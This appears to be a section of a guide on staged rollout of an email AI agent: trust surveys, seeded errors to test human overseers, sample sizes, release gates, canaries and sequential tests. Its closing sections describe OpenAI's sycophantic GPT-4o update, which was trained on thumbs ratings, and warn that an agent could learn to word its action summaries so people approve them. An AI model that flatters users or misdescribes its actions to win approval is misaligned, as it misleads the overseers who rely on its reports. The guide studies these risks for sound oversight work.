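Average trust scores can rise because users with low trust leave. Suppose that in the first week the 200 employees rate their trust at 5.0 out of 7 on average. Over the next month, 40 people whose average was 3.0 stop using the agent. The other 160 averaged 5.5 from the start, so a survey of current users now gives 5.5, although no one's rating has changed.

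The team can correct this by surveying people who quit, preferably within a week, while they remember why. If none of the 40 answers, the team can still calculate the lowest and highest possible averages for all 200, which are 4.6 if everyone who left would now rate their trust at 1 and 5.8 if they would all rate it at 7. People rarely abandon a tool because they trust it too much, so the true average is probably closer to 4.6. Some will have left for other reasons, such as a change of job, so the team should ask why they left.

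A study can lose its most enthusiastic users if it takes the AI away from them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. The developers submitted tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than in an earlier study declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

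The ten developers who returned from the earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size. If the email agent's team asked people to give up the agent every other day, its most satisfied users could drop out of the study in the same way, and the team would underrate the product. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. The team could similarly run a paid two-day comparison on a prepared inbox.

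### Before first use, after a session and after weeks

A survey before first use records what people expect of the agent. An employee who expected 99 of 100 drafts to be right may lose trust in an agent that gets 95 right, while a colleague who expected 80 may gain it. Without the earlier answers, the team would see that the two now disagree but not why.

*Missing Pieces* (2024) tracked gig drivers' trust in an AI tool that recommended work schedules. Researchers first asked about trust on day 0, immediately after the drivers saw a recommended schedule. The drivers then used the tool on seven days within a 14-day period, to allow for days when they weren't available. To reduce the burden on drivers, the researchers used only some items from existing trust questionnaires.

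The score after one session predicts later trust poorly. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier field test in which 15 drivers made ten trips with a simpler assistance system. Their acceptance of the system settled by the second trip, but their trust took until the fifth. A first-session survey is better for learning what confused people while they still remember it.

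Opinions can also become more divided with longer use. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after an 80-minute class on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and again after a 10-day project in a large existing program. After the class, 49.3% said their trust had risen and 16.9% said it had fallen. After the project, 39.4% said it had risen further and 36.6% said it had fallen. Of the 35 students whose trust had risen during the class, 14 said it fell during the project.

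However, the students' average agreement with all six statements in the trust questionnaire rose slightly after the project, although only one rise was statistically significant. Average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5. Individual students' ratings may have risen by more than others' fell, or some students may have misremembered how much they had trusted Copilot. The email agent's team should therefore link each person's answers over time and report how many people's ratings rose and fell, as well as the average.

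Shah and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the class, so they can't separate the effect of practice from that of instruction. But more than half of the students whose trust fell during the project mentioned incorrect code. A survey in the first hour would have missed those experiences.

### How trust changes after an error

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each trial. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose mildly while the pumps worked, but fell sharply after each of the two trials in which a pump failed.

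Yang and colleagues measured these changes over 40 trials of a picture-recognition task. In each trial, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so roughly three correct recommendations made up for one wrong one. At the end, average trust was 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% and 82 for one that was right 90%. Participants trusted the more accurate aids more, but they had received feedback after every decision, which users of an email agent rarely get.

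The drop in trust also depended on whether the mistake did any harm. Participants who were right at first lost 5.0 points of trust when wrong advice led them to change their answer, and 3.7 when they kept it. An employee who catches a wrong recipient before the message goes out will probably lose less trust in the agent than one whose message reaches the client, although the agent made the same mistake. Trust scores can therefore stay fairly high while attentive employees correct the agent's work, and those scores would poorly predict how less attentive users will fare.

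Studies differ on how quickly trust recovers after errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people judged 60 answers from a simulated AI that stated its confidence in each one. They bet up to 10 cents on whether they had judged each answer correctly. One group saw ten ordinary answers, five confidently wrong ones and then 45 more ordinary ones. It bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only ordinary answers. The group that saw the errors bet no more in the last 20 trials than it had soon after them.

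One confidently wrong answer lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance, while three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. The bets show how confident people were in their own judgement of the AI. They aren't a pure measure of trust, because a person could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. People had good reason to be less confident, since the errors had made the AI's stated confidence less reliable.

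In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people about their trust eight times during each of three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes. In the third drive, the automated car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, either early or late in the journey. Trust fell immediately and then returned to its earlier level. The effect was the same whether the failures came early or late.

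Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think this may be because they asked people at different times. One study asked only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds, and found that late failures did more damage. Another added up ratings from the whole session and found that early failures did more damage. Its total included the slow recovery after an early failure, but the session ended before much of the recovery from a late failure could be measured.

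Trust can even recover while the errors continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports a trial of a bathing robot in which participants answered trust questions at three points. Their ratings of the robot's reliability and competence fell when it began to make deliberate errors, then rose almost to their original level, although it kept making them. The researchers couldn't explain the recovery, but suggested participants may have seen the errors as minor. The email agent's team shouldn't treat a recovery in trust as evidence that it has fixed a fault.

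Over longer periods, what people experience may matter more than the number of sessions. Nkusi and colleagues had 45 people make five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days in a simulator of a car that steered and braked by itself in city traffic. In one of their two studies, the car sometimes warned the driver that it had reached its limits and handed back control four seconds later. The team concluded that experiencing these limits calibrated drivers' trust and kept them watching the road. Drivers still responded to unannounced failures in ways the team found alarming, even though the car monitored their gaze.

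None of these experiments used an agent that works on people's own mail, and most lasted minutes or hours, so the team will have to measure recovery itself. It could survey an employee the day after a visible error, a week later and four weeks later. On the same dates, it could survey a colleague with similar experience but no recent error. It should keep these answers out of the scheduled average, because they would over-represent people who have just had a bad experience. Every scheduled survey should also record the number of days since the person last noticed an error.

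### When the mix of users changes

A change in the mix of users can distort overall rates, just as a change in the mix of requests can, and a wider release brings in many new users. Suppose new users turn on auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, roughly the rates The Decoder reported from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the overall rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. If new users account for 80% of sessions after an expansion, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. This could look like a loss of trust, although neither group uses auto-approve less often than before.

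The mix can also hide a real change. If new users' rate rose to 25% and experienced users' rate to 45% during the same expansion, the total would fall slightly, to 29%, even though both groups were giving the agent more freedom.

The team can solve this by reporting results separately for cohorts, which are groups of people with similar experience, such as those with 1 to 10 sessions, 11 to 50, and more than 50. If it also needs a single number, it can weight the new rates by the old mix of cohorts. In this example, that gives 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 45% = 35%, a rise of five percentage points. The same method works for trust scores, interruptions and seeded errors.

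The most experienced cohort contains only people who stayed, so the team should also group people by the week they started and show what share of each group still uses the agent.

### How many people are enough

An average from a sample has a margin of error. For a 95% interval, the margin is

margin = t × s/√n

where *n* is the number of people, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is about 2.2 for 12 people and 2.0 for 100. Assume that usability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 0 to 100 scale. This is plausible but not certain. The trust scores that Yang and colleagues collected on similar scales had standard deviations from about 12 to 26.

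| People | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|
| 12 | about 13 points |
| 30 | about 7 points |
| 100 | about 4 points |
| 400 | about 2 points |

With 12 people, an average score of 70 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 57 to 83. That range is too wide to tell whether the score meets a pass mark, but 12 people can still find faults. If a button confuses one user in five, the chance that it confuses at least one of the 12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. For a problem that affects one user in 100, the chance is only 11%.

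Comparing two stages takes more people than estimating one average. With 100 people in each stage, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a fall from 74 to 70 could easily be chance. If the same 100 people answer at both stages and their scores correlate at 0.7, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, which is another reason to follow individuals over time.

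Measuring rare failures takes far larger samples. Suppose overseers catch all of 300 seeded errors. If their true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate could still be almost 1%. After *n* catches without a miss, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so the team would need about 3,000 such catches to bring the limit down to one in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to tests of the agent itself. It assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are when the same people answer repeatedly.

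### Many answers from few people

Group A, the more attentive of the two groups in the seeded-error example, caught 30 of 50 harmful actions. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of roughly 46% to 72%. But the 50 answers came from ten employees who each saw five harmful actions. An employee's five answers tend to be similar because they depend on how careful or hurried that employee is, so the 50 answers provide less information than answers from 50 different people would.

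The *design effect* measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per overseer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers from the same overseer. If all overseers are equally likely to catch an error, ρ is 0 and the 50 answers give as much information as 50 independent ones. If each overseer catches either all the errors she is shown or none, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5, so the 50 answers give only as much information as ten independent ones.

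If ρ is 0.2, the design effect for group A is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 50 answers then count as about 28 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 42% to 76%. The 0.2 is an assumption, and ten people are too few to estimate ρ well, so the team should try several values.

Even a small correlation matters in large logs. If 200 employees answer 250 requests each, the log contains 50,000 answers. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9, so those answers are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. Adding overseers therefore improves the estimate more than collecting more answers from the same people. When the team spreads 50 seeded errors across 200 employees, few people see more than one, so clustering reduces the effective sample size very little. The interval is still about 13 points either way, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 370 errors.

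### A schedule for the email agent

The team can realistically place those 370 errors at the second stage. If 1,000 testers each answer 20 requests a day and one request in 1,000 is a seeded error, this takes about 19 working days. To keep seeded errors from affecting trust scores, the team could randomly assign half of the 2,000 testers to receive seeded errors and the other half to answer surveys, after all of them have agreed to either.

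| When | 200 employees | 2,000 invited testers | 5% of subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Everyone: general trust in machines and expected accuracy | Everyone: the same questions, with the 400 randomly chosen subscribers reported separately | The same questions to a random 2,000 of those selected |
| After the first session | Watch 12 people work, then ask about ease of use | Two ease-of-use questions to the survey half | Two ease-of-use questions to the same 2,000 |
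| Weeks 1 to 4 | Three trust questions to a different 50 people each week | Three trust questions to a different 250 of the survey half each week | Three trust questions in week 2 to a new random 2,000 |
| After a visible error | The affected person and a similar colleague, after a day, a week and four weeks | The same, for people who report an error | The same, for people who report a serious error |
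| On quitting | Short interview with everyone | Trust questions and the reason for leaving, to everyone | The same questions to a random sample |
| End of week 4 | All 11 survey questions, to everyone including people who quit | All 11 questions to the survey half, including people who quit | All 11 questions to a new random 2,000, including people who never opened the agent |
| Seeded errors | 50 in weeks 5 to 7, after the last regular survey | About 370 during weeks 1 to 4, in the other half | Only for subscribers who agree |

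The team has enough subscribers to work with a low response rate. About 5% of ESET's standard users answered at least one question. At that rate, about 100 of 2,000 people invited would answer, enough for a margin of error of about 4 points. But those 100 may differ from the 1,900 who don't answer. To check, the team could offer to pay a random 100 of the 1,900 to answer, then compare the two groups.

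The team should set these dates before each stage starts. If it chooses them after looking at the logs, it may be tempted to wait until people have got over a bad week.

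## Deciding whether to expand, hold or narrow a rollout

At the end of a stage, the email agent's team has survey scores, logs and the results of seeded errors, but no standard formula for turning them into a decision. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no widely accepted standard exists for when a team has tested an agent enough, so teams set acceptable failure rates project by project. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists when to warn, pause, roll back or shut down as an open question. The thresholds below are therefore only examples, and each team has to set its own according to how much harm a mistake can do.

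### Writing the gate down

Each rollout decision should cover one specific change, because different changes need different evidence. The email agent's team is considering whether to admit 2,000 testers, who would still approve every message and deletion, and whether to let people auto-approve calendar invitations. The testers could still stop a bad action, so it matters how many errors people catch. Nobody sees an auto-approved invitation before it goes out, so that decision depends on the agent's accuracy and on how easily people can withdraw a wrong invitation.

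| Evidence | Admit 2,000 testers | Auto-approve calendar invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own errors | At most 1 harmful proposal in 1,000 | At most 1 wrong invitation in 1,000 |
| Seeded errors caught | At least 80% | Not relevant |
| Stopping and undoing | 9 in 10 people can stop the agent from their phone within a minute | 9 in 10 people can withdraw an invitation within a minute |
| Understanding | 9 in 10 people know which actions need approval | 9 in 10 people know that invitations go out without a request |
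| Trust | No minimum, but most people's estimates of the agent's accuracy are within 5 points of its test results | The same, for invitations |

The team should set these thresholds before it sees any results. After months of work, a team that finds a detection rate of 76% can easily persuade itself that 75% is good enough, even if it would have required more at the start.

The team should also decide how certain it needs to be. If it compares the measured detection rate directly with the 80% floor, overseers who really catch only 78% of errors will pass nearly one time in five in a test with 370 seeded errors. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the 95% interval to be above 80%. Employees would then have to catch 46 of the 50 seeded errors the team had planned for them. Those who really catch 85% would pass only about one time in nine, compared with about two times in three if the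 team used 370 errors. The team could collect 370 in about 23 working days by seeding one request in 250, though more frequent errors may make people more alert.

Next, the team needs to name who decides. The product manager knows the agent best but usually wants to release it. A similar conflict arises in clinical trials, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting them, favours having an independent committee assess results as they accumulate. *Build trust through identity, guardrails, and observability*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends a governance board that approves changes in what agents can do. A company too small for a board could give its head of security a veto.

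The gate also needs rollback triggers, each with a response the team has agreed in advance. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes linking observable changes in an agent's behaviour to one of four responses: blocking the action, rolling back, continuing with reduced abilities, or escalating. For the email agent, one confidential message sent to the wrong client could suspend sending for everyone until an engineer finds the cause. If wrong deletions rise, the agent could lose its permission to delete. Any action that skips a required approval could shut the agent down.

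The person on call must be able to do this without waiting for a meeting, and the team should rehearse it before the release.

### When trust and detection disagree

People may trust an agent more when they miss its errors than when they catch them. In this table, trust counts as high if most employees expect the agent to be right at least as often as it was in tests.

| | Employees catch at least 80% of seeded errors | Employees catch fewer than 80% |
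|---|---|---|
| High trust | Expand, if the agent's own error rate and the expected harm are acceptable | Hold, or remove permissions, until detection improves |
| Low trust | Keep the current permissions and find out whether the agent deserves the distrust | Narrow the release and fix the approval screen or the agent |

High trust with poor error detection is easy to mistake for success. Employees are happy and approve nearly everything, and they rarely complain because they can't report errors they haven't noticed. Expanding the release would give the agent to more people who can't supervise it. The team should stay at 200 users or reduce what the agent can do, for instance by having it move messages to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them.

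Employees may be good at catching the agent's mistakes but have little trust in it. If the agent makes many mistakes, their distrust is justified and the agent needs work. If it is accurate, they are checking more than they need to, and the team could show them its record on each kind of action. Expanding the rollout may be safe in that case, although many of the new users might stop using the agent.

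When trust and usability are both low, employees suspect that something is wrong but can't find it, so the approval screen needs to show them more of the evidence.

The table is about admitting more people. It can't justify auto-approve, which removes the requests in which employees catch errors.

### Weighted scores and separate minimums

A company may prefer one overall score to a list of conditions. Suppose that satisfaction is 95, usability is 85 and detection is 60, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

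0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 + 25.5 + 18 = 81.5

The agent easily passes an overall mark of 75, but it would fail a minimum score of 80 for error detection. With the same satisfaction and usability scores, it would still pass the overall mark if employees caught only 39% of errors. Satisfaction and usability probably also overlap, as trust and usability ratings do, so 70% of the overall score may reflect much the same impression.

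Weighted scores make a team state its priorities, and they settle cases where one measure improves and another gets slightly worse. They work well for qualities that can compensate for each other, such as speed and a pleasant layout. But a pleasant layout can't make up for a serious harm, such as a client's contract going to a competitor.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for recommending a product change. The rule has four separate conditions: at least one success metric improves, every guardrail metric passes its test, no metric is significantly worse, and checks on the experiment itself find no fault. A guardrail metric is one that mustn't fall by more than a set margin. The email agent's team could treat detection as a guardrail, along with any human oversight that the law requires.

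Each separate minimum, or guardrail, gives a good product another chance to fail by bad luck. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that if a good product has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time. With three guardrails, it passes them all 51% of the time. To raise that to at least 80%, the team needs enough data to give the product a 93% chance of passing each one. The team should therefore set minimums only for the few things it would stop a release over.

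Some companies use scores to decide on software releases. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the widely used release tool Spinnaker, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a marginal mark of 75, and putting critical metrics in their own group. A pass mark of 95 leaves much less room than 75 for good results to mask a bad one. For an agent, the safest combination is a weighted score for comfort and convenience, plus a veto for poor detection or a high error rate.

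### How harm grows with the release

A gate based only on rates can miss the total amount of harm. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

expected harm = N × h × m

where *N* is the number of actions the agent proposes, and *h* and *m* are again the harmful share and the miss rate. If the agent proposes one harmful action per 1,000 and overseers miss 40% of them, 100,000 actions lead to 40 harms and a million lead to 400.

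The email agent would reach these totals in 25 working days. At 20 requests a day each, the 200 employees answer 100,000 requests in that time, and 2,000 testers answer a million. At the larger size, the company has 400 mistakes a month to deal with, even though neither the agent nor its overseers got worse. To stay at 40, it would have to cut the agent's error rate to a tenth or the miss rate to 4%.

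The benefits also grow tenfold, so if a release was worthwhile for 200 people, there is a fair argument that it is worthwhile for 2,000, provided each mistake is small and harms the same person who benefits from the agent. The argument is weaker if the mistakes harm clients, or if the company can investigate only 100 incidents a month and has to leave the other 300 uninvestigated. It also fails if the company accepted the first 40 harms partly to learn about the agent, because a larger release doesn't bring ten times as much learning. A larger release also makes rare, serious harms more likely. If one harmful action in 1,000 exposes a client's private file, the chance of at least one exposure is about 4% with 40 harmful actions and 33% with 400.

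A team can use its limit on harm to decide how large the next stage should be. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method for this from the ride-hailing company Uber. The developer chooses the largest tolerable loss and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and the method calculates how many users can get the feature next.

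For the email agent, suppose the company can handle 100 harms in 25 days and accepts a 10% risk that the expected number is higher. It has found 40 harms among 200 employees, or 0.2 per person. Because of chance, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.25, so the next stage should have 100/0.25 = 400 people, not 2,000. If some harms have gone unnoticed, 400 would also be too many.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method by adding an artificial fault to a feature and accepting a 10% risk that losses would exceed a set limit. Losses exceeded the limit in about 10% of simulated rollouts and 12% of those based on real data. With fixed daily schedules, the share ranged from 5% to 22%. But their faults were common enough to measure within days, unlike a rare disaster.

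### Canary releases and A/B comparisons

A canary release gives a new version of a product to a small group for a limited time and compares it with the version everyone else has. Google's *Canarying Releases* shows how this limits failures. If a faulty version fails on 20% of its requests and handles 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. That low overall rate also makes the fault hard to see, so the team needs to report results for each version separately.

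Chamley, a solutions architect at Google Cloud, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The estimate is for ordinary software, not AI agents.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users over five days. Until the last stage, an equally large control group keeps the old version. At each stage, the developers can turn the feature off, keep it at the current percentage or expand it to more users. Zhao and colleagues point out that an absence of alarms doesn't prove that the feature works, because the group may be too small to reveal a fault.

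Both groups should use the product at the same time, because a comparison between this week and last week also picks up holidays, deadlines and everything else that changed. People should also be assigned to the groups at random, so comparing the 200 employees with the 2,000 testers isn't a proper A/B comparison.

The email agent's team could test auto-approve for invitations by randomly giving it to half of the testers while the rest keep approving each invitation. To test the agent as a whole, the team could compare its users with people who write their own email. Those people also sometimes send messages to the wrong person, so the comparison would show how much harm the agent adds or prevents.

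The groups may still affect each other. If the agent sends confusing invitations to colleagues in the control group, those colleagues will lose time too, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Google therefore recommends absolute limits alongside the comparison. The team should stop if both groups lose mail, even in equal amounts.

A canary for an agent may need to last longer than one for a website. A crash is visible at once, but an employee may not notice a missing message for two weeks, so a three-day canary could show no problems even though the agent is deleting the wrong mail.

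### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A team with a dashboard will want to check it every day, but ordinary statistical tests assume a single look at the data. At the usual 5% level, a single test finds a difference 5% of the time when none exists. Each further look raises the risk of at least one false alarm, which reaches about 14% with five evenly spaced looks.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, show that constantly checking a test's results can more than double the false-alarm rate by the time the test has 10,000 observations. Someone who keeps testing until a result is significant will eventually get one, even if the two versions are identical. As a result, a team may withdraw a sound agent, or it may expand a release because of an improvement that was only luck.

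People keep checking the data because they want to find real effects quickly and the data are already on the screen. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix, trying to catch faults early, repeated tests designed to be used once. Telling people not to look would be irresponsible when the data might show harm.

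Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For planned looks, *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes two methods from clinical trials. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time. With five looks, that threshold is a difference of about 2.4 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single look. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at about 4.6 and falls to about 2.0 at the last look, so the trial stops at an early look only if the difference is very large.

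Other sequential tests allow any number of looks. They keep a score that starts at 1 and, after each observation, multiply it by how much more likely that observation would be if the two versions differed than if they were the same. If the versions are the same, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every email and stop when the score reaches 20, while keeping its false-alarm risk at or below 5%.

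Checking results continuously requires a wider margin of error, which is at least about 3 standard errors with the formula that Zhao and colleagues use. If 100 testers in each group give usability ratings, a difference of 6 points might be enough in a single planned comparison, but a team that checks continuously would need about 9.

Companies already offer such tests in commercial products. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) report in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* that Adobe's version performed better than traditional tests on simulated data and thousands of real experiments.

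Repeated observations from the same person distort sequential tests too. Zhao and colleagues got too many false alarms until they corrected for this by estimating the variation between groups of users. Averages can also hide the worst cases. Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because a new version can have the same average delay as the old one but make more people wait a very long time. Two versions of the email agent may lose the same number of messages per person on average, even if one loses a few people's entire inboxes.

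After some events, such as a confidential message going to the wrong client, the team should narrow the rollout without waiting for any test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises choosing monitoring methods according to the harm done by false alarms and by late detection. If a false alarm stops the agent from sending email, employees write their own for an afternoon, so the team can tolerate quite a few.

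### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Seeded errors and incident counts cover failures that the team already knows about. The team can also estimate the chance that the next action will fail in a new way, using the Good–Turing estimator from 1953. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of actions tested. Suppose the team has tested 10,000 actions and found 12 types of failure, four of them only once. The chance that the next action fails in a new way is then about 4 in 10,000. With 2,000 testers and 40,000 actions a day, the team should initially expect about 16 such failures a day.

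This estimate isn't designed for repeated checking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on the probability of a new type of failure that remains valid however often a developer checks it. The developer chooses an acceptable probability and tests until the limit falls below it. In tests on real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than limits based on the older formula.

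The method gives a team a defensible reason to stop testing, but it doesn't measure severity, so an odd greeting and a deleted archive each count as one new type of problem. The method also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, or that the team knows how they differ. Attackers who invent new malicious emails break that assumption.

### AWS's graduated autonomy

Amazon's cloud business has published one of the more detailed designs for changing an agent's permissions automatically. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score puts the agent in one of four tiers:

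| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation. To move up, it must score 5 points above the bottom of the next tier throughout a 50-action window, which prevents it from switching back and forth between tiers. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor or if the system detects an attempt to hijack it.

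The floor is essential because an agent with a safety score of 60 and perfect scores on everything else would otherwise qualify for full autonomy, with an average of 92. AWS doesn't suggest a value for the floor.

The system also plants cases with known right answers in normal traffic. If the agent uses the wrong tools, or the right ones in the wrong order, the system records a failure. These cases test the agent, not its overseers, and the design doesn't measure how many harmful actions people catch.

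Operators affect an agent's safety score by rejecting its proposals. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. This cap makes sense when operators are attentive, but it disappears if they approve everything. Groups A and B in the seeded-error example both rejected 7.8% of actions, so the cap would be about 92 for both, although group B caught almost no errors. When group A became more suspicious and caught ten more errors, it rejected 14.4% of actions. The cap would then fall to about 86, so the same agent would seem less safe because people were supervising it more strictly.

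Fifty actions are also too few to reveal rare harm. An agent that proposes one harmful action in 1,000, on average, has a 95% chance of proposing none in 50 actions. Even if the rate is one in 50, the chance is 36%.

AWS reports no trial of the design and no results from companies that use it, and there seems to be no independent test. A team could reasonably borrow the separate safety floor, slow promotion and immediate demotion. AWS describes the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, and there is no evidence that they distinguish safe agents from unsafe ones.

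### When a team is rewarded for approval

Suppose the email agent's team gets a bonus if the approval rate reaches 98%. The team could improve the agent, but it could also enlarge the "approve" button, bundle ten actions into one request, have the agent write more confident summaries, or stop the agent from attempting the tasks that people refuse most often. Any of these changes might raise the approval rate, but only improving the agent, and perhaps avoiding those tasks, would make anyone safer.

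Trust scores are just as easy to raise. The team could send the survey right after successful tasks, or invite only people who still use the agent. An agent can also get higher ratings by praising people and agreeing with them, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. This can happen without dishonesty. A designer who tries five approval screens and keeps the one with the highest approval rate may have picked the one that discourages reading.

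The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the team for approval and trust. A company could instead reward it for useful work that needs no later correction. But employees may not notice some mistakes until months after the company has paid the bonus. The team could also still improve its record by making problems harder to report.

The company can also require the team to report approval together with detection and false alarms. A new screen that raises approval from 92% to 97% would then count as an improvement only if employees still catch as many errors. This makes cheating harder, but the team could still seed easier errors or teach employees to recognise them. The company needs someone outside the team to write the errors, replace them regularly and keep them secret. That person will know less than the team about how the agent fails. They will also still work for the company, so an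 outside reviewer may be worth paying for before a large expansion.

Independent audits of approved actions can also find harm that overseers missed, but that harm is so rare that auditors may have to read thousands of actions to find any. If four in 10,000 approved actions are harmful, auditors who read 1,000 at random will find none about two times in three. They would need to read about 7,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They can read fewer by concentrating on deletions and messages to new clients, as long as they also read a small random sample of everything else, because the team may have misjudged where the agent does harm.

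## How AI developers have used user signals in release decisions

A team can overvalue users' approval even if nobody pays a bonus for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT largely because the people who tried it liked it, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described several decisions in which they weighed ratings, approvals and reports from users against other evidence. Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can rarely check them.

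### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had reviewed the update:

| Review step | What OpenAI looks at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
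| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to experienced staff who spend time with it | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, usage patterns | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

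The experts didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their vague doubts and several good results. It launched because of the positive signals from users, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and, based on what it saw, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the rollout took only about a day, the small A/B test was in effect the last check before full release. By the time wider feedback came in, the update had reached a product with 500 million weekly users.

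### Why the ratings looked good

The update also used the thumbs ratings in training as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were made at the same time, nobody can say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

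The A/B test then used thumbs ratings to judge the result. A company that trains a model to score well on a signal and then tests it on the same signal will probably see an improvement, even if the model has got worse in ways the signal doesn't measure. Suppose one conversation in ten is about a personal decision, and flattery raises the share of positive ratings in those conversations from 60% to 80%. If nothing else changes, the overall share rises by two percentage points. This would count as a success in the test, although the whole gain comes from the conversations where flattery is most dangerous.

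OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate advice before acting on it, so a larger A/B test would have measured their first reaction more precisely but wouldn't have shown what happened next. OpenAI said it would heavily weight long-term satisfaction, which is better, though people can also stay satisfied with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

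OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to judge whether a few testers' unease was reason enough to hold this one, even if the case looks clear in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and a rule that any unease blocks a launch might have stopped most of them. A more practical rule would require the team to find the cause of a doubt before launching. In this case, a few dozen conversations in which testers proposed bad ideas might have been enough to find it.

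### What carries over to agents

A chatbot user reads the answer she rates, but the email agent's user may see only a summary of what the agent did. She could give a thumbs up to "I've cleaned up your inbox" without knowing which messages the agent deleted. Approvals have the same weakness as ratings if a developer uses them in training. The agent could learn to propose better actions, but it could also learn to describe its actions in ways that people accept.

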